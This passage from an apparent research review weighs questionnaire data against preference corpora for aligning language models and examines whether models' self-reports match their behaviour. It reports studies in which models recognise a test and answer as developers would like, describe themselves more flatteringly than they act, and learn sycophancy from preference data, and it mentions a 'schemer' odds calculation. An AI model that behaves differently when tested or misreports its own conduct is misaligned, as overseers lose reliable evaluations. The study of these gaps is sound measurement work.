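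The total is also what Meta had, not what a model needs. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness data but only a sample of the rest. Accuracy was still rising as more data came in, so 3 million isn't a threshold of any kind. HH-RLHF is about a seventeenth of the size, yet it was enough to produce an assistant whose replies crowdworkers preferred to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. (Bai and colleagues caution that this may not hold for real tasks.)

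Cost is a better argument for questionnaires. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) repeats another blog's estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. If that is right, each of Meta's own comparisons cost about $5.60. But developers don't have to spend this again for every user. The *PRISM-X* experiment, for example, trained one model on everyone's ratings and then learned a few settings for each person.

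### How much information one person supplies

A choice between two replies can provide at most 1 bit of information, and answers to 120 five-point items can provide at most about 279 bits. In practice, people provide well below both limits, especially on the questionnaire.

Take the choice first. Suppose one reply really is better, we have no idea beforehand which one, and each labeller picks the wrong one with probability *e*. Two labellers then agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, and a single choice provides

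$$I = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits about which reply is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This corresponds to an error rate of 16%, so each choice provided about 0.36 bits.

The wording of the question makes a large difference to how much information a comparison provides. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time, which works out to 0.18 bits per comparison. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% and 66.53% of the time. Together, the two judgments provide about 0.55 bits, three times as much.

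Pairs of similar replies provide the least information about preferences. Meta asked its annotators how much better the preferred reply was. On the helpfulness test set, the reward model picked the same reply as the annotator for 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", but for only 54.7% of those marked as negligibly better or unsure. Annotators also agreed with each other less when the replies were similar.

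The calculation treats all disagreement as error. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that this is right for counting the words in a document but wrong for judging whether a text is sexist, where people's backgrounds legitimately lead them to different answers. If a disagreement is genuine, we learn more about the labeller from the choice and less about which reply would suit everybody. Telling genuine disagreement from error requires several people to judge the same replies. In Community Alignment, at least ten people did so for each of 2,582 prompts, while HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt.

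For questionnaires, a rough estimate can start from the reliability of the scores. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, a score with reliability *r* provides

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-r}$$

bits about the true score. The four-item facet scales in Johnson's web samples had an average alpha of 0.75, which gives exactly 1 bit per facet. The 120 items cover 30 facets, so they provide about 30 bits if the facets are unrelated, and fewer in practice because facets of the same trait go together. If we only want the Big Five, with alphas of 0.81 to 0.90, the whole questionnaire provides 6 to 8 bits. Single answers also reveal specific tastes that the facet scores leave out, but without a retest we can't separate these from random error.

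So the 279 bits shrink to 30 or fewer. Thirty bits is still about as much as 80 pairwise choices provide at 0.36 bits each, and a respondent can supply it in 10 to 20 minutes. PRISM participants made about 18 comparisons in 70 minutes, including the survey, so questionnaires remain the faster way to collect bits about a person.

These are bits about a trait, however, and an assistant has to choose a reply. If Ana's answers *A* are related to the better reply *C* only through her traits *T*, then

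$$I(A;C) \le I(T;C)$$

We can't learn more about the right reply to Ana from her questionnaire answers than we would from knowing her traits perfectly. The answers don't help at all when she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, because the correct reply is the same for introverts and extraverts.

Even on matters of taste, a questionnaire may provide very little information about a person's choices. Suppose extraverts prefer the livelier of two replies 55% of the time and introverts 45% of the time. Knowing for certain whether Ana is an extravert or an introvert then provides 0.007 bits about her choice, about a fiftieth of what one noisy judgment provides about the better reply. The questionnaire's value therefore depends on how strongly traits predict choices, as well as on the number of items.

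### What each kind of data covers

The corpora cover most of what people use assistants for, as well as when an assistant should refuse. For its safety data, Meta had annotators write prompts designed to draw out unsafe replies and then label the replies. In 18% of the comparisons only the preferred reply was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Personality and value questionnaires have no items on whether a program runs, whether a summary left out the main point, or whether a model should explain how to make a bomb. Someone's answers about security or obedience might hint at their view on the bomb question, but a developer would still have to guess which requests they would want a model to refuse.

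The corpora are weaker on factual accuracy than their size suggests. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with broken links.

The corpora also miss some preferences that questionnaires capture, because people can only choose among the replies they see, and models tend to write replies with similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* showed 15,000 people in five countries replies to everyday requests, written to represent different values. In every country, people's choices ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) and self-expression. The English replies of 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. An annotator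 who would like a religious reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" can't record that preference if both replies are secular, but they could still express it by answering a survey item on the importance of religion.

The researchers' remedy is to ask one model for four replies that represent diverse values. On average across models, this raised the share of sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing survival values from 30% to 53%. The researchers then trained Llama models to favour each of the four values, using PRISM's prompts. Models trained on ordinary replies did little better than chance against the originals, while those trained on the more varied replies won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both picked the preferred replies and judged the results, the experiment tests whether preference pairs can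 teach a value but not whether people want it.

The two dimensions come from the World Values Survey, so questionnaire research helped determine which differences annotators should see. Using the research this way doesn't require treating a survey answer as a judgment on a reply.

Asking people directly about AI also can't replace watching them choose. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated how much qualities such as creativity had mattered in their choice of model. These ratings correlated only weakly with the importance participants had given the same qualities in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may have obscured the connection.

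Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. A comparison of two replies doesn't record this distinction, and a rating records it only if the questionnaire item asks about it.

### Whether more data helps with subjective preferences

A large enough preference corpus would make questionnaires unnecessary if a reward model could learn everything from more votes. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs and tested them during training on adversarial, objective and subjective pairs. The adversarial pairs contained a planted error or an off-topic reply. The objective pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer to a question in maths, coding or another subject. The subjective pairs recorded which reply Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators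 or GPT-4 had preferred.

The loss on adversarial pairs fell steadily with more data for models of every size. On objective pairs, only the largest model improved consistently. On subjective pairs, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

Wang and colleagues think style is part of the reason. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many human and AI judges like long, heavily formatted replies. When the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold text, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human judgments. But more training data still didn't help, and the researchers leave the reason open.

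Another possible reason is that forum votes contain little information about values. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as one trained on the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%). The models could therefore learn what they did about good replies from maths answers alone.

Data closer to the test does help somewhat. Wang and colleagues also trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum data:

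| Training pairs | Chatbot Arena votes predicted | Correct code identified |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| About 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 65.1% | 75.0% |
| About 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 68.1% | 82.3% |

The datasets differ in more than size, but as in the main result, the gain was much larger on code than on votes. Starting from the forum-trained model added another 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points on the votes. More data can therefore improve performance on subjective preferences, but slowly.

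The experiment uses no information about the voters, so it doesn't test whether such information, which questionnaires could supply, is what's missing. The evidence from PRISM is discouraging, since participants' stated priorities didn't noticeably improve Chen and colleagues' predictions.

### Whether annotators have the preferences they report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that judgments of actual replies are a less firm standard than critics of questionnaires may assume, because annotators often have no preference or make one up on the spot. They say developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's judgments.

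Researchers looked in PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases of inconsistent ratings for identical exchanges, and attributed 57% to the lack of any real preference and 32% to preferences that people had constructed on the spot.

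These percentages describe 44 cases selected for being inconsistent, not PRISM as a whole. Many people have no settled view on how good a greeting is, but that is little evidence about their views on abortion. A 15-point shift on a slider may not change which of two replies a person prefers, and reward models are normally trained on that ranking. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that the slider adds noise.

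Their other dataset, PluriHarms, has ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave a 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a 0 to a similar request worded differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of their annotators gave harm ratings averaging 13 points higher than the less consistent half. They report this difference as the effect of filtering out the less consistent annotators, but filtering would raise the overall average by only about half as much. They also report that filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and strictness may be partly an artefact, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has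 no room for their ratings to differ and so looks very consistent. If so, filtering by consistency would select strict annotators rather than those with the most genuine views. The researchers haven't tested whether such filtering produces better reward models.

A second complaint about preference data is that it teaches models to flatter users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this by having a language model grade how far replies in three corpora agreed with the user. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of a sample. The last column is the second minus the third:

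| Corpus | Preferred reply agrees more | Preferred reply agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement is weak, and it is often largest where the user is right. One exception is Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. This difference suggests that flattery depends on who judges, what they see and what the instructions ask for, so developers can reduce it by collecting data differently.

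This study measured labels but didn't train models on the three corpora, so a small bias in the labels could still become larger in a trained model. Arora and colleagues' results suggest this could happen, because their DPO training made models more sycophantic whichever value they selected for.

Personalization has a similar problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, the largest effect they measured. Their users were invented, but a profile based on questionnaire answers could plausibly have the same effect.

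The doubts about genuine preferences also apply to questionnaires. Much of the evidence that Ghafouri and colleagues cite comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Later studies found that many people stop giving an opinion when "I don't know" is an option, that wording changes answers, and that different groups interpret the same item differently. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete replies is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question.

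Questionnaires have better tools for finding these faults, including reverse-scored items, retests and checks on whether items work the same way in different groups. Personality items also ask about habits that most people have plenty of experience with, such as starting conversations. Converse's problem is more likely to affect attitude items on subjects that respondents have never thought about.

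### Which direct comparisons exist

Among the experiments in the table below, only the one by Agarwal and colleagues uses the same method to train models on questionnaire-based data (PLURAL) and on a preference corpus (Community Alignment). Two others compare training methods instead of kinds of data. Nie and colleagues made their ratings and DPO pairs from the same value statements, and Zhu and colleagues used the same people's answers for PAS and DPO. The experiments in the last two rows measured whether people liked actual replies, but neither trained an assistant on questionnaire answers.

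None of the first three studies compares a questionnaire-trained model with a corpus-trained one on general helpfulness or on refusing harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues' trial with general requests comes closest, but it had three participants and compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. A fairer test would start from a model with no preference training, spend the same amount on each kind of data, and have people judge the replies to ordinary and harmful requests.

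| Comparison | Scale | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues: DPO on PLURAL or on Community Alignment | India: about 18,000 pairs from 100 respondents, against 54,000 pairs | Match with national scores on dilemmas; choices of 72 evaluators in India and Brazil | PLURAL matched better; evaluators' overall preference for it wasn't significant |
| Nie and colleagues: SFT on ratings or DPO on pairs | 594 value statements | Verdicts on 2,902 Reddit posts | SFT shifted verdicts more |
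| Zhu and colleagues: PAS or DPO | 300 people per inventory, up to 120 answers each | Distance from the person's own ratings | PAS came closer |
| Chen and colleagues: reply ratings with or without stated priorities | PRISM participants | Which of two replies a person rated higher | At most 0.02 points better with priorities |
| *PRISM-X*: a description of the user in the prompt, or training on everyone's reply ratings | 530 people | Users' ratings of conversations, compared with the ordinary model | −3.6 with the description, +4.3 with training |

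## Whether changed answers mean changed behaviour

Suppose training changes a model's answer to "I would lie to get ahead" from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to answer differently while lying as much as before. If the second outcome is common, changed answers are weak evidence of changed behaviour.

This objection mixes three doubts that need different evidence. A model's answers may depend on trivial details of the prompt, leaving no stable answer to measure. Even stable answers may not measure the same thing in a model as in people. And whatever the answers measure, training a model to change them may not change its behaviour.

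### Whether a model's answers are stable

In 2023, the format of a question often affected a language model's answer more than its content did. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and recorded the probability each gave to the letters A, B, C and so on. All the models had a bias involving the letter A, which was strongest in the small ones. Swapping the answer options "male" and "female" could change the population GPT-2 seemed to represent from mostly men to mostly women, or the reverse.

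The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options, which cancels this bias. In models without instruction tuning, the averaged answers were close to an even split for nearly every question. This cast doubt on some earlier findings about which groups' opinions models reflect. A model that gives 50% to "yes" and 50% to "no" will seem to represent a group in which 55% say yes much better than one in which 90% do, even if its answers contain no information about either group. Instruction-tuned models' averaged answers varied more between questions but were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

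That can be consistent with the cultural-tuning experiments, in which models gave too little variety. A model that always picks option A is completely certain each time, but averaging over all orders of the options spreads its choices evenly across the answers.

The answers of more recent small models still depend heavily on the wording and format of the prompt. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters fill in a Big Five questionnaire as five different characters. For each character and item, they combined five wordings of the character description, five of the instructions, five of the item and five sets of answer labels, such as 1–5 or A–E, into 625 prompts with the same meaning. Between two such prompts, a model's answer distribution moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model.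 The instructions and the labels usually mattered more than the wording of the character description or the item.

For most models and items, the four kinds of rewording together explained more of the variation than the choice of character did. Larger models did better, but even at 14 billion parameters some items failed this test. The test is strict, though, because it compares the sum of four influences with a single one. If all five mattered equally, rewording would account for 80% of the explained variation. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the characters may reveal little about personality. On the other hand, they never reversed the order of the options, so they left out one of the main problems from 2023.

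The method used to get a model's answers can also determine whether it seems to share a population's values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the average squared difference from human averages, with all answer scales converted to 0–1. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering and sampled its words at random from its probabilities, it differed from Americans by 0.022. When it always took the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188. For comparison, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. The choice of method therefore determined whether the model was closer to Americans than Germans are to Iranians.

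A model can match a country's average answer on every question and still combine opinions in ways that few people there do. When Libovický compared the links between answers to different questions, the distance between Mistral and Americans was 1.62, while human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's links were also too strong, possibly because it answered all the questions in a single conversation and could stay consistent with its earlier answers.

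### What recognizable items measure

Stable answers can still mislead if a model recognizes what a question is testing. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested this by comparing two profiles of the same eight open models. One came from standard questionnaires on Schwartz values and the Big Five, and the other from 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible responses. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close each response was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires about themselves. A response counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who scored higher on benevolence tended to rate it closer to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30). The researchers then measured how likely each model was to write each response.

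If questionnaires describe a model's behaviour, the values it rates highly should also be the ones in its likeliest responses. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings:

| Comparison | Schwartz values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and likely responses | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and likely responses | 0.28 | 0.11 |

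The models also gave similar ratings to items about the same value, as people do, but this pattern disappeared in the responses. The value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings on the longer values questionnaire, where random labels would explain 23%. It explained no more of the variation in the likelihood of responses than random labels would.

Some of that contrast may come from the measure. How likely a model is to write a response depends heavily on the response's length and wording, which could hide any effect of values. However, the gap in rankings remained when the researchers adjusted for length. The pattern is also weak in people, though the responses do carry a little information about values. When other participants' average ratings replaced the models' probabilities, the value explained 8% of the variation, compared with 2% for random labels.

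The researchers' explanation is that it is easy to recognise what a questionnaire item measures. An item about having a forgiving nature is obviously about agreeableness, but it is not obvious what is measured by a reply to someone wondering whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend. When the models had to say whether an item measured a given value or trait, their F1 scores averaged 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires and 0.09 on the realistic responses, where answering yes every time would have scored about 0.12. People might not do much better on the realistic responses, since the labels come from modest correlations that a reader can't see in the text.

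A model that recognizes a test can give the answer its developers would like. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this with mental health questionnaires. When ChatGPT and Grok were given a whole questionnaire at once, they often identified it and gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. But Gemini often reported severe symptoms even after identifying the test.

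The eight-model study tested this explanation directly by rewriting 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. On the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation that the trait explained fell from 49% to 24%. On the values questionnaire it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be chance. The new items also describe narrower and more extreme habits, so people's answers to them might be less consistent too.

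Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models before and after tuning, the share that the value explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original values items but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten items. All four pairs showed this difference, but the sample is small, and the Big Five questionnaire showed no consistent pattern. Tuning also raised the scores for socially desirable values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in only seven of 12 on the realistic responses. The realistic responses changed in similar ways across models, but those changes had almost nothing in common with the changes in the questionnaire scores.

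If questionnaire items are easy to recognize, a model may learn only a rule like "if the statement is about security, answer 1". That rule wouldn't apply when someone asks whether to leave a permanent job for a start-up, because the request doesn't mention security or ask for a number. The model's advice would therefore stay the same.

But the same clarity may make an item a strong training signal. If a model uses one internal representation of dishonesty both to understand questionnaires and to decide what to write, an obvious item reaches that representation directly, while an obscure item could be about several things at once. In the earlier calculation with an assistant and a schemer, one item that the schemer is four times as likely to endorse shifts the odds about as much as five items that it is only 1.3 times as likely to endorse. The dark-trait experiments, in which a few dozen blunt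 items also changed answers to moral dilemmas, fit this view better than the idea that the model learns a separate rule for each topic.

Which effect is larger depends on whether models use the same representations to describe themselves and to act. One could test this by training one copy of a model on the original items and another on the rewritten ones, then comparing the advice they give.

### Self-reports and behaviour

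Most studies of conduct check whether existing models that describe themselves in a certain way also act that way. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then had them do tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, the model chose how many cards to turn over when each could bring a gain or a loss. Others tested whether the model associated social groups with good or bad words, whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its view on a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

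Only about 24% of the links between a trait score and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the human direction. Prompts that described the model as agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in to the user.

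This was a hard test to pass. Much of the variation within a model came from random seeds, sampling settings and small changes to the prompt, so a run of GPT-4o that scored as more agreeable may not have differed from the others in any lasting way. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20.

Several of the same researchers therefore tried again with more specific questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a particular task, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at roughly 0.25 to 0.50. The table shows the models' results with the questions and the task in the same conversation and in separate ones. The last column shows how well the behaviour matched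 between the two set-ups.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Avoiding biased associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Big Five scores did not predict behaviour in either set-up. On the first three tasks, the specific questions predicted behaviour as well as they do in people, but only within one conversation. Answers about giving in to the user stopped predicting behaviour once they were no longer in the model's context, so the questionnaire had apparently worked as an instruction. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between answers and behaviour across separate conversations.

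Kocielnik and colleagues treat the negative result for bias as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But a developer who trusted the models' stated intentions would have picked the most biased ones.

These results suggest that training on items about a specific behaviour may be more likely to change that behaviour than training on items about broad traits. But each specific item covers less of what an assistant does, so questionnaire data would lose some of the density that makes it attractive.

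Questionnaires written for people may also cover the wrong things for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The models' answers were extremely consistent. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40. For caution it was negative, at −0.14, although people agreed relatively well on which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

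Question format also affected how the models ranked. Their ranking on agree/disagree items was unrelated to their ranking on scenario items, even when both were about the same tendency.

Values show a similar gap, but its size depends on the measure. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 combinations of country and topic, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Stated value and chosen action disagreed in only 14 to 19% of cases, but F1 scores ranged from about 0.18 to 0.56, while random answers scored about 0.3. The two measures differ because F1 here reflects only how well the rejected values match, and the models rejected few.

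The match between a model's statements and its choices is better compared with the match expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices matched about 85% of the time. Unrelated answers would have matched about 71% of the time, given how often it rejected values in each task, so its statements were informative about its choices. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figures are 81% and about 78%, so its statements were barely informative. The models also only chose between short written descriptions of actions, which makes this test closer to a second questionnaire than to a test of real conduct.

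Other recent work also finds that models' descriptions of themselves often don't match their behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most acted impulsively in more than half of the scenarios based on the questionnaire's statements. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave as agents in everyday tasks. They named their own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Reasoning first doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found a gap between models' stated values and the dialogue they wrote, even when they reasoned explicitly about values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

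Even where a self-description is right, it may not be about the model in question. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine behavioural evaluations and models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model predicted how often it would do something, such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, in a range of situations. The researchers compared these predictions with its measured behaviour and with predictions from other sources:

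| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
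| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' answers seem to contain some information about how AI assistants behave, but little about how the model answering differs from other assistants. Frontier models were no better at identifying these differences. Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general mainly made its answers more flattering, lowering its estimates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

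### Why this gap doesn't settle the case against training

All these studies are evidence against using a questionnaire to predict how a model will behave, but they are weaker evidence against using one to change its behaviour. Suppose ten models all rate their impulsiveness at 2 out of 7 because their developers taught them to sound careful, but they differ a lot in how they act. Their answers then don't predict how impulsively each one acts. Training one of them to answer 6 could still make it more impulsive.

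Prompts that assign a character are closer to an intervention, and most of the evidence from them suggests that changed answers do not mean changed behaviour. In the eight-model study, telling a model to answer as, for example, a right-wing or an elderly person shifted its scores on the longer values questionnaire in much the same direction as the real differences between people. The average cosine similarity was 0.60, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated, but it was −0.03 for the model's likely responses. Fine-tuning may have deeper effects because, unlike a prompt, it changes the model's weights.

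Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Training on self-descriptions can therefore change behaviour, though this doesn't show that behaviour changes to match the description. Training on ratings has also had mixed results. It clearly shifted verdicts on Reddit dilemmas but produced hardly any reliable shifts in text adventures.

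### How the choice of test decides the verdict

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) show how one training run can look like a success or a failure. They fine-tuned five models, from Gemma 2B to GPT-3.5, on 2,467 personal essays whose writers had been classed as high or low on each Big Five trait. They also trained some versions on half of a personality questionnaire. They then tested the models on the questionnaire in several formats.

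Training worked by the usual standard of steadier answers, reducing the variance of the models' ratings by roughly 15 to 33%. Results on individual traits were close to those of earlier work, which reports accuracies of about 60 to 80%. But Rajput and colleagues also counted how many of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits each model reproduced in full. No model reproduced more than three, compared with one by guessing, and an untuned Gemma 7B also reproduced three.

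Each of these measures has a weakness. The variance was apparently calculated across all 32 personality types. If so, a lower figure could mean that the models had become less responsive to their assigned type, which would be a failure. The all-or-nothing count can be very low even when a model is moderately accurate on single traits. A model that is right 60% of the time on each of five independent traits would match only about 8% of full profiles, or two or three out of 32.

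The low scores are also surprising, because the prompts told the models which traits to show, and Han and colleagues found that such prompts reliably change questionnaire answers. Scores this close to guessing may reflect weak models or a scoring problem as much as the essays. None of the measures tests behaviour, so a model that matched all 32 profiles could still give everyone the same advice.

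### What a sound test would need

The test should use items that were not in the training set, ideally ones that don't reveal what they measure. Held-out items from the same questionnaire rule out memorization, but a model could still pass by learning a rule such as "disagree with anything about power".

The test also needs a different format from the training. If training used ratings, the test should avoid numbers and single letters, since the model may have learned a habit that applies only to scales. The test should also omit the training instructions, and no questionnaire should appear in the same conversation, because a model can treat its own earlier answers as instructions.

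Most of the evidence should come from open-ended tasks in which the trait matters but nobody mentions it. To test for caution, one could ask the model for help with investing an inheritance, planning a mountain hike or deleting old files from a server, and see what it recommends or does. People who don't know which model they are judging should rate at least some of the results. In the study by Contreras, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. This single comparison only just reached significance, but it suggests that a questionnaire could pass a test that used only AI judges even if people's ratings wouldn't support it.

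Unrelated abilities and traits need checking too. A model that has become worse at following instructions may seem more reckless only because it follows just part of the request. Knowledge and maths tests don't detect changes such as harsher verdicts, so the test should also include requests for advice to which the trained trait is irrelevant.

Finally, the comparison model should have had the same training on its own unchanged ratings, a control that Nie and colleagues used in their text adventures but not for the Reddit verdicts. Invented figures for a model trained to be more or less cautious show why it matters:

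| Model | Risky plans recommended | Change from untuned model | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 30% | – | – |
| Control, trained on unchanged answers | 38% | +8 | – |
| Trained on more cautious answers | 34% | +4 | −4 |
| Trained on less cautious answers | 46% | +16 | +8 |

Compared with the control, the model trained for caution moved 4 points toward caution, and the model trained for recklessness moved 8 points toward recklessness. Fine-tuning itself shifted both models 8 points toward recklessness, so when they are compared with the untuned model, training for caution seems to have backfired and training for recklessness seems to have had a larger effect than it did. If the training data came from a real person, the test would also need a model trained on somebody else's answers.
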